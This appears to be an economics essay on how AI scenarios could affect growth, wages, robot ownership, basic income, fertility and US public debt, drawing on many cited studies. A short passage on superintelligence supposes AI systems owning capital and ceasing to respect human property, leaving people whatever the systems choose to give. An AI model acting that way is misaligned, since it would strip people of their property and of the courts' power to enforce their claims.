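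Respondents disagreed more about AI's economic effects than about its pace, and the table partly reflects this. Economists and AI experts gave almost the same odds of substantial progress, but the AI experts expected much faster growth if progress was rapid. Most of the disagreement, however, was within the groups. Individual economists were also very unsure, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7% a year for growth in the rapid scenario. Learning for certain that progress will be rapid would raise the median forecast from 2.5% to 3.5% and still leave a range six percentage points wide. Better forecasts of AI progress alone would therefore do little to reduce a finance ministry's uncertainty about growth.

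### Why the survey and the models differ

The machines in the economists' rapid scenario are at least as capable as those in Sumner's second scenario, but Karger and colleagues specified only what the machines could do, while Sumner specified that billions of robots are already doing almost all jobs. If more than half of all adults are still working or looking for work in 2050, robots are probably not doing almost all jobs, so the economists evidently expected much less automation than Sumner's scenario describes.

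We can use the weak-link formula to estimate roughly how much work machines would have to make free for the economy to become 25% larger. The share is about 20% if the elasticity is 0.5, about 40% if it is 0.3 and about 60% if it is 0.2. The economists' forecast is therefore compatible with Jones and Tonetti's model if machines take over only part of the work by 2050. Models of explosive growth assume that machines have already taken over all of it.

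In their written explanations, economists mostly cited slow adoption, as with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars, ageing populations and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed economy. Some thought growth would slow if AI led many people to stop working. That would be true if output still depended on their work, but where robots can do every job, people can stop working without reducing output.

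In Karger and colleagues' survey, the 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect AI to make scientific breakthroughs big enough to outweigh all the obstacles. Some doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure in such a world. GDP could miss much of the benefit. If AI found cures for several common cancers, patients would value them far more than the price of the treatment, but only the price would be included in GDP.

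Sumner's middle scenario calls for a forecast of growth in a world where robots already do nearly all paid work, but nobody in the survey had to make one. The estimates below come closest. They measure different things over different periods, so only the broad differences between them mean much.

| Nearest scenario | Source | Growth estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Acemoglu | AI adds about 0.07 points a year to productivity growth in the near term | AI can do few valuable tasks reliably and profitably |
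| Slowdown | Jones and Tonetti, first simulation | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Machines keep improving as they have since 1950 |
| Between slowdown and human-level robots | Karger and colleagues, economists | 3.5% a year in 2045–2049 | AI and robots are extremely capable by 2030, but firms adopt them slowly |
| Between slowdown and human-level robots | Karger and colleagues, AI experts | 5.3% a year in 2045–2049 | The same capabilities, with larger economic effects |
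| Human-level robots | Jones and Tonetti, second simulation | Nearly 10% a year by 2040, and an explosion around 2060 | All machines improve as fast as the computer industry's, and no essential task always needs a person |
| Human-level robots | Bayesian Investor | At least 30% a year by 2040 | Robots match people at general work around 2030 |
| Human-level robots or superintelligence | Erdil and Besiroglu | Roughly 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 | AI can broadly replace human labour |
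| Superintelligence | Trammell and Korinek | Growth that keeps accelerating | AI automates both production and research, and no other input runs short |

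## Wages, ownership and the claim that everyone could live like a billionaire

In his middle scenario, Sumner imagines everyone living like "billionaires" on a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment with no conditions, and jokes that the "b" would stand for billionaire. He seems not to mean this literally, since he puts the word in quotation marks, but taking the claim literally gives some idea of how much billions of robots could produce.

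### A billionaire's budget for everyone

World output is about $120 trillion a year, or roughly $14,500 for each of 8.3 billion people. The average US worker produces about $190,000. If ten billion robots each produced that much, total output would be

10 billion × $190,000 = $1,900 trillion

This is about 16 times today's world output, or $230,000 a person. A family of four would have $920,000 a year, which very few families have now.

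Someone with $1 billion can probably spend about 3% of it, or $30 million, each year without running it down. For everyone to spend that much, world output would have to be about 2,100 times what it is today, and each person would need about 160 robots. Ten billion robots would therefore give each person less than 1% of a billionaire's budget.

The gap narrows if robots work around the clock and each does the work of three and a half people. Ten billion of them could then produce about $800,000 per person, and each person would need about 45 robots to live like a billionaire. Giving everyone that many would take more than 370 billion robots, which at 500 watts each would use about 40 times as much electricity as the world now generates.

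Falling prices alone wouldn't let everyone live like a billionaire. A $30,000 robot that lasts three years costs $10,000 a year before electricity and repairs. Twenty of them would cost $200,000 a year and could do the work of 70 full-time servants, who would cost $3.5 million at $50,000 each. Someone with $800,000 a year could afford the robots. But with ten billion robots, there would be only 1.2 per person, so most people couldn't have 20 at any price. Prices can fall for everyone only if robots need less time to make each thing. If they could make everything a billionaire buys in a tenth of the time, each person would need only four or five robots.

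The comparison in dollars can also mislead because it can miss improvements in quality. Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men in the world, died of an infected abscess in 1836, and no amount of money could have bought him an antibiotic. Software can spread such improvements even more widely, because copying it costs a company almost nothing. If an AI doctor became better than any human one, billions of people could use the same doctor as a billionaire.

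How soon output could grow this much depends on the growth rate. The world economy grew 3.5% in 2025, according to International Monetary Fund figures in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. In a model of full automation by Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, output eventually grows 18% a year. With a constant population, the times are:

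| Output needed | At 3.5% a year | At 18% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times today's ($230,000 a person) | 81 years | 17 years |
| 2,100 times today's ($30 million a person) | 222 years | 46 years |

No country has sustained 18% growth for anywhere near 46 years. But at that rate, most people alive today might live to see the $230,000 world, which would be an enormous improvement for nearly everyone if the income were evenly spread.

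### What robots cannot multiply

Sumner makes an exception for "exclusive goods like oceanfront homes". Estimates of the length of the world's coastline range from about 360,000 km to 1.6 million km, depending on how finely geographers measure it. With a house every 20 metres, the whole coastline would hold between 18 million and 80 million houses, while the world has more than two billion households.

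Suppose 1,000 families bid for 100 seafront houses, and everyone's income rises sixteenfold. The 100 richest families can still outbid the rest, so the main effect is to raise the price of the houses and make their owners richer. Robots could ease the shortage a little by building artificial islands or making remote coasts pleasant to live on.

AI progress can't give everyone high social rank, because only 1% of people can be in the top 1%, however rich everyone becomes. Economists call a good positional if its value depends on having more or better than other people. Examples include the best table in a restaurant and a place at the most admired university. Cowen (2026), in *The Fertility Crash Will Make the World a Small Town*, expects AI to push people to find new ways to stand out. He also expects falling birth rates to deflate the housing market, so land in general may get cheaper even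 if the most admired beaches don't.

Billionaires enjoy having far more than other people, and growth can't give that to everyone. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) questions whether the rest of a billionaire's lifestyle is worth pursuing. It argues that extra income does little for wellbeing once people's needs are met, and that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment because people tend to use efficiency gains to consume more. This argument is stronger against the $30 million target than against the $230,000 one, since billions of people still can't meet their essential needs.

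### Wages when computers can do everything

Most people now get most of their income from work, so wages under full automation matter a lot to Sumner's claim. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work. For each kind, some finite amount of computing power can replace a person, though it may cost too much to be worth using. He counts the energy and machines needed for physical work as part of computing power, and assumes that total computing power grows without limit.

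Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy and delivering goods are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics are supplementary, even though people value them.

Suppose that at first only people could deliver goods, while computers did everything else. Deliveries would be a bottleneck, so their price would rise as computing power grew, until it was cheaper to use computers and firms automated them. The same thing happens to every other bottleneck. Some supplementary work may stay with people, because its price never rises enough to make automation worthwhile.

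If all work is a bottleneck, output eventually becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power that would replace all its workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Today, better machines usually make workers more valuable, because each needs the other. In this equation they simply add up, so more computing power does nothing for the value of a worker.

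For example, suppose the computing power needed to replace an accountant could produce $40,000 a year in some other use. A firm would pay an accountant up to $40,000 a year to free that computing power. If the economy's computing power then grew tenfold, the accountant would still free the same amount and still earn $40,000. People who do supplementary work that hasn't been automated earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise firms would replace them.

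Workers' share of income, H / (Q + H), tends to zero as Q grows. It is 50% when computers can do as much as all workers, and 1% when they can do 99 times as much. It is very uncertain how soon the share will fall. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and a 2023 estimate of about 10^21 for all the world's computers. Those computers would then equal between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and on these figures workers would keep nearly all the income for a long time. But the brain may be a poor guide to how much computing power it takes to replace a person. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's computers alone could run about 20 million AI researchers.

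Restrepo concludes that average wages end up higher than before AGI, even though labour's share of income disappears. If AGI made workers worse off, a typical group of them could move to a zone without it and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy, they would therefore stay outside the zone only if they earned at least as much there.

### Objections to Restrepo's model

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, think the benefit to workers is much less certain. Restrepo's baseline is an economy with no computing power, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. Workers who left for a zone without AGI would also need today's equipment, most of which belongs to other people. Thompson and colleagues add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

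They also question the assumption of constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both workers and computing power doubles output. A limited supply of rare-earth minerals could prevent this, because neither people nor computers can create more of them. The equation also treats output as the same thing as satisfaction. People change what they buy as they get richer, have enough of some things, and want others mainly for status, so doubling output might not make them twice as well off. Some people also want work for its own sake.

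Restrepo accepts that his argument about wages fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. He replies that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. Even so, a tenant's wages might fall while their rent went up.

Thompson and colleagues' last objection is that computing power may not keep growing. Yearly gains in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52% around 2000 to 4% between 2015 and 2018, though gains in the specialised chips used for AI have slowed less. Thompson and colleagues also cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Their example of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, on which the best AI had scored 16% against an average of 62% for people, is out of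 date. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Why wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model

Korinek and Suh also let machines take over every task, but in their main simulation wages rise slightly and then collapse. Workers in their model earn more than machines as long as

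K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. K counts machines in units that can each do as much of a task as one worker. Automation raises the right-hand side and investment raises the left, so workers' pay depends on a race between them. At the start, machines can do 61% of tasks, which makes the right-hand side about 1.6, while there are 4.6 units of machinery per worker. At 90% the right-hand side is 9, at 99% it is 99, and under full automation it is infinite. No amount of investment can then keep workers scarce.

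Wages can fall suddenly. In one illustration with ten units of machinery per worker, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91%. In the simulations, wages collapse a little before full automation if AGI takes 20 years, and after about three years if it takes five. If some tasks always need people, wages can recover once investment catches up. A fixed supply of land or minerals makes the outlook worse. When such resources earn 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even if automation never speeds up, and growth eventually stops.

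The apparent conflict with Restrepo mostly disappears once we compare wages in three versions of Korinek and Suh's economy:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage in the model's units |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| 61%, the starting point | 1.4 |
| All | 0.5 |

Workers do best in the middle row because they can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, and plentiful machines make those tasks valuable. Restrepo compares full automation with the first row, while Korinek and Suh compare it with the second. The workers in Korinek and Suh's model end up no worse off by Restrepo's standard, but they lose almost two-thirds of their pay compared with today, which is surely the comparison that matters to someone with a job.

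But Korinek and Suh hold the general level of technology fixed in these simulations. If new technology made people and machines equally more productive, wages would rise in proportion, and a 2.8-fold improvement would restore today's wage. So whether wages end up above or below today's depends on how much technology improves. In both models, though, nearly all the income eventually goes to owners under full automation.

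The 18% growth rate also depends on unusually high saving. Each year in the model, a machine produces half its own value and 10% of machines wear out. People eventually invest 56% of output, so growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 18%. At today's investment rate of about 20%, growth would be zero. Investing 56% also leaves only 44% to consume, so reaching a budget of $30 million each would take 51 years instead of 46.

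*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models how pay could stagnate in the nearer term, well before full automation. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. Output is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Total pay is then 0.45 × 1.32, or 59% of what output would have been without AI, compared with 60% before. Workers as a group therefore gain nothing, while owners' income rises by about 80%. Wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other jobs, such as construction, are 34% higher. The model leaves out advances in robotics, so it resembles a world where AI's cognitive abilities advance faster than robots do more than it resembles Sumner's middle scenario. The paper doesn't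 assign a probability to the extreme scenario.

### Who would own the robots

If robots produce $230,000 per person and nearly all of it goes to the robots' owners, most people's income depends on how many of them own robots. Suppose the richest 10% own 90% of the robots and nobody earns wages. The richest 10% would receive about $2.1 million each, and everyone else about $26,000. The average would still be $230,000, the same as if everyone owned an equal share.

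Ownership today is very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) report US coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

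Even small investments would grow enormously in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, where machines earn about 40% a year after accounting for wear. A person who put $10,000 into them and reinvested all the earnings would have $8.4 million after 20 years. Someone could cite this growth as a reason to leave ownership alone. But a person who started with nothing could save only from wages, which would have collapsed, so the example is also an argument for giving everyone a small stake early.

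Universal basic capital would do this by giving everyone shares in companies or in a public fund. Payments would grow automatically with the economy, and the shares would insure people against losing their wages to AI. If AI disappoints, the shares would be worth little, but people would still have wages. One proposal would make large firms hand over part of their shares in proportion to their sales in the country, so that they couldn't escape by moving abroad. Existing owners would probably see this as a tax. Growiec and colleagues also warn that people must not be able to sell their holdings, or ownership would become concentrated again. A ban on selling would protect people from bad decisions, but it would also stop them from using the money for a house or a business.

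A basic income is simpler, and people who need money now can spend it. Trials have generally found that it improves wellbeing and does little to discourage work, which would matter less under full automation anyway. However, no country has adopted a permanent scheme. The payment would also have to rise with the economy. At 18% growth, output doubles about every four years, so a fixed payment would lose half its value relative to average income in that time. Owners would have a reason to lobby for smaller increases.

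Someone also has to pay for it. Growiec and colleagues review several taxes that could do so:

| Tax on | Argument for it | Argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, including computers and robots | It reaches the income that grows most under full automation | Owners can move capital abroad or understate its value |
| Use of AI software | Ownership of AI is extremely concentrated, so the tax could reduce inequality quickly | Software becomes abundant, and the income shifts to the owners of hardware |
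| Consumption | At a constant rate, it doesn't discourage investment | Poorer people spend more of their income, and the tax misses anything AI systems use for their own purposes |
| Land | Nobody can hide land or move it abroad | Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and that share has been flat |

If seafront and other good locations are among the few things that remain scarce, the income from land may rise and a land tax may become more useful. Another option is to auction permits for building robots and computers, and share out the proceeds. Companies would have to pay before building anything, so this would be harder to evade than a tax on profits. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the income from it.

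All of these schemes need political support, and workers may have less power to demand them. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI "we would not be missed". Strikes would then put no pressure on employers. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power, in which case people might not even receive the wages that the models predict. Setting up a scheme while employers still need workers would therefore be safer.

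National schemes would also leave out most of the world. A country that owns few robots and imports its AI would have little income to share, and it could tax foreign owners only on their business there. Sumner's "we all" therefore requires either ownership spread across countries or payments between them far larger than any governments have agreed to.

### What superintelligence would change

Restrepo's results require AI that can do all human work, but the AI doesn't have to be smarter than people. Superintelligence could make output grow faster by finding better materials, cheaper energy and more efficient robots, so people could reach the $30 million budget sooner.

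A superintelligence's effect on wages would depend on what it discovered. Suppose it found software that halved the computing power needed for every task. Each unit of computing power would then produce twice as much, but each worker's labor would replace only half as many units, so wages would stay the same while total output rose. If it made people and machines equally more productive, perhaps through better medicine or materials, wages would rise too. Workers' share of income would still fall toward zero as computing power grew. Even a superintelligence couldn't put everyone in the top 1%, because that position is defined relative to other people.

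People might not remain the owners of capital, which would be a bigger change. Growiec and colleagues describe a dual economy in which AI systems own capital, legally or otherwise, and reinvest what they earn. Inequality among people might fall, but only because AI would be taking a growing share of all income. If AI systems stopped respecting human property altogether, people would receive whatever the systems chose to give them, possibly nothing. Shares, taxes and basic incomes depend on courts and governments that can enforce them against whoever controls the robots.

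## Births, ageing and population in each scenario

Income per person also depends on population, which on present trends will start to fall this century. In *World Population Prospects 2024*, the United Nations (UN) projects that the population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then decline slowly to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN puts the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80%, up from about 30% in its estimate ten years earlier.

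At current rates, the average woman worldwide would have 2.25 children, down from 3.31 in 1990. Where few people die young, about 2.1 children per woman keeps a population stable, and more than half of all countries are below that. The world's population is still growing mainly because past growth has left it young. Couples have fewer children than their parents did, but there are so many couples that births will outnumber deaths for decades.

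Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, group the UN's fertility figures by region:

| Region | 2017 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa, without South Africa | 5.01 | 2.81 | 2.03 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 3.31 | 2.31 | 1.84 |
| India | 2.14 | 1.69 | 1.68 |
| United States | 1.70 | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| Western Europe | 1.54 | 1.50 | 1.59 |
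| China | 1.60 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong | 1.21 | 1.24 | 1.47 |
| World | 2.37 | 1.94 | 1.80 |

Small differences in fertility rates have large effects on population over a century. At a rate of 1.4, each generation is two thirds (1.4 / 2.1) the size of the one before, so a thousand people have 667 children, 444 grandchildren and 296 great-grandchildren. At South Korea's recent rate of 0.72, they would have only about 40 great-grandchildren.

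### Whether the peak will come sooner

Some economists think the UN's figures are too high. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that global fertility has probably already fallen below the replacement rate. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that the two economists expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, three decades earlier than the UN projects.

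Part of their case is that recent birth counts fall short of the projections. In 37 countries, parents had about 1.65 million fewer babies than the UN had projected, a gap of 9.3%. Fernández-Villaverde points out in the Washington Examiner's *The world's birthrate may already be below replacement level* that the UN estimated 705,000 births for Colombia, while the national statistical agency counted 510,000. Late registration could explain some of these gaps, but probably not one as large as Colombia's.

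He also argues that 2.1 is the wrong threshold for the world as a whole. In Britain, 1.06 boys are born for every girl, so women need 2.06 births on average to have one daughter. About 98% of girls live to childbearing age, which raises the threshold to 2.1 (2.06 / 0.98). In poorer countries fewer girls survive, so the global figure is closer to 2.2, which is roughly the world's current fertility rate.

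Low fertility has spread beyond rich countries. Thompson writes in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that Tokyo has a higher fertility rate than Mexico City or Bogotá. Geruso and Spears (2026) report in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that two thirds of people live in countries where fertility is below replacement.

Nobody knows whether fertility rates will recover. When women postpone having children, the yearly rate drops below the number they eventually have, so it may rebound a little once the postponement stops. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect little more than that. They guess that East Asia will stay near 1 child per woman and northern Europe near 1.5, but add that AI could change this. For 24 countries with rates below 1.4 and populations that have already peaked, the UN puts the chance of a return to 2.1 within 30 years at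 0.1%. No known economic force pulls fertility back to exactly 2.1, a point the economist David Weil makes in the title of his 2024 paper, *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*.

### Why fewer people could mean fewer ideas

A smaller population needs fewer houses and less food, but it also finds fewer new ideas. Charles Jones, whose work on weak links appears in the growth forecasts, gave this best-known reason to worry about a smaller population. He argued that living standards depend on the total number of ideas people have found, because everyone can use an idea, such as the formula for a vaccine, once somebody has worked it out, whereas a sandwich feeds only one person.

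In the simpler model of Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, the stock of ideas A grows at a rate proportional to the number of people N:

(dA/dt) / A = α N

Here α measures how good each person is at finding ideas. With a constant population, growth continues at a constant rate forever. If the population shrinks by a fraction η each year, growth shrinks at the same pace. Suppose income per person grows 1% a year today and the population falls 1% a year. Growth is down to 0.5% after about 70 years and 0.25% after 140. All the growth that will ever happen adds up to g/η, where g is today's growth rate, so income per person levels off at

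e^(g/η) = e^(0.01/0.01) ≈ 2.7

times its present level. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, because living standards stagnate while the population goes on disappearing.

His second model allows for ideas getting harder to find, with the same exponents λ and β that describe AI research:

(dA/dt) / A = α N^λ A^(−β)

With values of β between 2 and 3, taken from case studies of past research, income ends up only 60 to 90% higher than today. If the population stayed constant instead, income growth would slow down, but income would still rise without limit.

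Jones also modelled parents choosing how many children to have, and found that if a society waits too long to encourage births, its population would shrink towards zero even under a perfectly wise planner.

Geruso and Spears (2023) also worry that, in the far future, a small population could die out in a disaster that a larger one would survive.

The Empty Planet result applies to the very long run, and several things could postpone it. Only about one person in 800 is a researcher. If that share rose tenfold, the number of researchers wouldn't drop below today's level until the population had been shrinking by 1% a year for 230 years. The extra researchers might be less talented on average, but billions of people have never had the chance to do research.

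Low birth rates also seem to have been good for income so far. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) compared countries' birth rates in 1950 with their growth between 1970 and 2020. One fewer birth per 100 people was associated with 26.8% higher output per working-age adult, and total output was no lower. Countries with lower birth rates also produced more patents for labour-saving technology. The researchers think a shortage of young workers pushes firms to automate. Deaths in the Second World War support this interpretation. Military deaths, which were mostly of young men, predicted higher output per worker later, while total deaths predicted lower output.

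This evidence doesn't refute Jones. The world's population more than doubled between 1970 and 2020, and a country with few births could import ideas from everywhere else. Comparing countries shows the effect of one having fewer babies than its neighbours, but it doesn't show what happens when births fall everywhere.

### What machines that do research would change

In the slowdown scenario, people still have to find the ideas, so Jones's problem remains and growth would eventually stop. AI that stopped improving could still raise the level at which income stagnates. If it permanently doubled what each researcher achieves, income in the simpler model would end up 7.4 times today's level instead of 2.7 times. In the model where ideas get harder to find, income would end up about 90% higher than today instead of 60%, using the more pessimistic of Jones's two sets of values.

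In a slowdown, old people would also still depend on other people for care, because robots that can't yet do housework won't be able to help many of them with tasks such as getting out of bed. The UN expects 2.2 billion people to be aged 65 or over by the late 2070s, more than the number of children under 18.

In the human-level robots scenario, machines can do the research. Restrepo extends his model of full automation to science and finds that technology then improves in step with computing power. If computing power grows at a rate g_Q, long-run growth is

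technology: g_Q / β

output: g_Q × (1 + 1/β)

Neither formula includes population size. If computing power grows 10% a year and β is 3, technology improves by 3.3% a year and output grows by 13.3%. If the population also shrinks by 1% a year, income per person grows by slightly more than 14%, because fewer people share the output.

Growth in Restrepo's model is steady partly because he assumes computing power grows at a constant rate. If a richer economy built chips faster, growth could accelerate. His result also requires machines to take over every essential part of science. Testing a new drug, for instance, requires human volunteers, and a shrinking population has fewer of them. Better simulations might make most trials unnecessary, but if they didn't, a shrinking population would still slow science, though less than in Jones's model.

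Low fertility is unlikely to prevent human-level AI from arriving unless the slowdown is extremely long, because the stagnation Jones describes takes a century or more to develop. If human-level AI arrives in the next few decades, there will still be plenty of people to build it.

### Whether automation makes up for ageing

Benzell and colleagues ask whether automation could replace the output lost to low birth rates this century. Their model divides the world into 17 regions whose people work, save, retire and die, and each region decides every year whether to adopt the most automated technology available. They ran it with the UN's 2017 projections and again with the 2024 projections, which show far fewer births in China.

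| Population projection | Pace of automation | World output in 2100 (trillions of 2017 dollars) | China's output in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN 2017 | Recent trend continues | 852 | 218 |
| UN 2024 | Recent trend continues | 768 | 115 |
| UN 2024 | Ten times faster until 2050 | 942 | 160 |

World output in 2100 is 10% lower under the newer projections. Fast automation more than makes up for this loss, but slowly. In 2050, world output is only 2% higher with fast automation than without it, because investors mostly move their money from other regions to the countries that automate first. China recovers less than half of its loss. It puts off adopting the new technology until 2042 because its labour is still cheap. Sub-Saharan Africa does not adopt it this century and ends up 23% poorer than it would be without fast automation.

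The fast case involves much less automation than Sumner's middle scenario. Owners of capital receive 60% of US income in 2050, up from 34%, and workers receive the other 40%. Under full automation, nearly all income would go to owners, and the number of workers would hardly affect output.

The model also leaves out Jones's mechanism, in which fewer people produce fewer new ideas. Benzell and colleagues set each region's productivity growth in advance, so a smaller population makes fewer goods but ideas keep arriving at the same rate. When they lowered fertility everywhere by half a child per woman, world output in 2100 fell by a third but output per person barely changed. Their estimates therefore apply to the effects of having fewer workers, and may be too optimistic about a long slowdown.

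### How AI might change births

The birth rate affects the economy, but AI could also change the birth rate. Its effects on income and on parents' time could move the birth rate in different directions, and there is little direct evidence because nobody has observed births in a world without work.

Countries have had fewer children as they got richer, but higher wages also increase the pay parents give up to care for children, so the historical record doesn't show the effect of wealth alone. Income from shares or a basic income would make families richer without increasing the pay they give up, so the old pattern might not hold. Robin Hanson's *16 Fertility Scenarios* (Overcoming Bias) includes one in which fertility starts to rise with wealth once people are rich enough. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick already expect richer people to have more children than poorer people in the same country,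 though still too few to replace themselves.

Governments that pay people directly to have children have had little success in raising birth rates. Singapore has committed almost S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for its 2026 financial year, Aris reports, but its fertility rate fell to a record low of 0.87 children per woman in 2025.

A parent who earns $50,000 a year and switches to half-time for six years to care for a child gives up $150,000 in pay. If full automation made wages collapse, most of that loss would disappear, while income from shares or a basic income would continue. On this reasoning, human-level robots without superintelligence should favour births, although raising children would still take time from rest and other activities.

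**Cheaper childcare.** Support for families, including free childcare, would help only a little, according to a projection study reported by BioEdge (2026). With it, 30 countries and territories would have fertility rates below 1.3 in 2100, instead of 94, but most countries would remain below replacement. A robot nanny could help much more than a nursery, since it could work nights and weekends. But parents might respond by raising their standards of parenting, as many already have with homework and organised sport.

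In Hanson's "Last Career" scenario on Overcoming Bias, AI takes over most jobs, and many people are eager to become parents because parenting is one of the few meaningful activities left that people are reluctant to hand to machines. Hanson thinks this would have to happen before a falling population shrank the economy. The scenario resembles Sumner's idea that family life could replace work.

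## Public debt and policy when nobody knows which scenario is coming

Governments have to set taxes, pensions and borrowing years before they can know how far AI will advance. US federal debt reached 100% of GDP in April 2026, and interest on it costs $88 billion a month, according to Fortune (2026). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes projections for Congress, expects the debt to reach 175% of GDP by 2056 if policy doesn't change.

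Waiting to see how AI develops is also a decision, because the debt keeps growing. The columnist Matthew Yglesias complained in February 2026 that almost every debate about medium-run policy now turns into an argument about AI's future. The economist Brad DeLong replied in *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession* that giving up on planning for this reason is "almost surely not rational".

### Counting on a lottery win

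Sumner thinks US fiscal policy is increasingly unsustainable by the usual measures, and he likens budgeting for AI riches to counting on a lottery win. He concedes that very fast growth could make the policy sustainable, and he notes that many AI experts put the odds of such riches close to 100%.

The comparison with a jackpot is a little unfair, since AI riches are certainly more likely, but Sumner's advice applies even when a windfall is likely. A family with an 80% chance of a large inheritance would still be unwise to borrow against all of it if they would lose their home in the other 20% of cases.

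Others treat growth as the main plan. CFR's *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Group of 20 meeting that growth is the only way out of debt. The economist Tyler Cowen considers AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), which describes his May keynote. He expects AI to raise annual growth only from about 2% to 2.5%.

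Even a modest rise in growth could help a lot. *Will AI save the U.S. fiscal situation?* (2026), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, quotes an estimate by Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron that an extra half percentage point of growth would hold US debt near 124% of GDP in 2055, instead of 172%. Cowen hopes for a modest gain, while Sumner warns against counting on a fabulous one, so they disagree less than they seem to. But a government that relies on growth still needs a plan in case growth falls short. Auerbach and Gale (2026) find that without major policy changes, only quite favourable assumptions would make US debt sustainable.

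### The arithmetic of debt

The ratio of debt to GDP changes each year according to

next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + deficit before interest

where r is the average interest rate on the debt and g is the economy's growth rate, both after inflation. The deficit is also a share of GDP. Interest makes the debt larger, and growth makes it smaller relative to the economy. The cases below all start with debt at 100% of GDP and keep the deficit before interest at 3%.

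| Interest rate | Growth rate | Debt after one year | Debt after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.5% | 104% of GDP | 188% |
| 5% | 10% | 98.5% | 79% |
| 12% | 10% | 105% | 215% |

In the last row, the economy is almost seven times its present size after 20 years, yet its debt-to-GDP ratio has more than doubled. Fast growth reduces the ratio only if interest rates don't rise too.

### Why interest rates might rise too

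The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that faster growth from AI would raise interest rates, and that rates could rise before the growth arrives. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and many would rather borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so that expectation should raise rates too.

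Economists often write the first effect as

r = ρ + θg

Here g is the growth of consumption per person, ρ measures how much people prefer to consume now rather than later, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 1.5% implies an interest rate of 2.5%, as in the first row of the table. Growth of 10% implies a rate of 11%, and the debt still rises to about 104% of GDP after a year. With θ at 1, the interest rate exceeds the growth rate by ρ, so faster growth barely slows the rise in debt relative to GDP. If θ is 1.1, growth of 10% implies a rate of 12%, as in the last row.

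This is only a rough guide. Governments usually pay less interest than the formula implies, because investors value safe bonds. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) adds that an AI boom might hold rates down by attracting foreign money, or push them up by requiring heavy investment in computers and energy. CBO assumes that rates rise by about as much as productivity growth does.

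Lustig and his co-authors expect the opposite effect on US government bonds. Faster growth would increase the tax revenue that backs the debt, so investors should accept a lower return. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth, fully reflected in prices, would cut yields by about 0.7 percentage points. Both effects could occur together, and the extra tax revenue might outweigh the reluctance to save if growth rises slightly, while the reverse might be true if it rises enormously. Kevin Warsh, President Trump's nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, hoped that AI-driven growth could justify lower interest rates, according to a column in Gulf Today (2026). If Chow and his co-authors are right, very fast growth would make lower rates hard to sustain.

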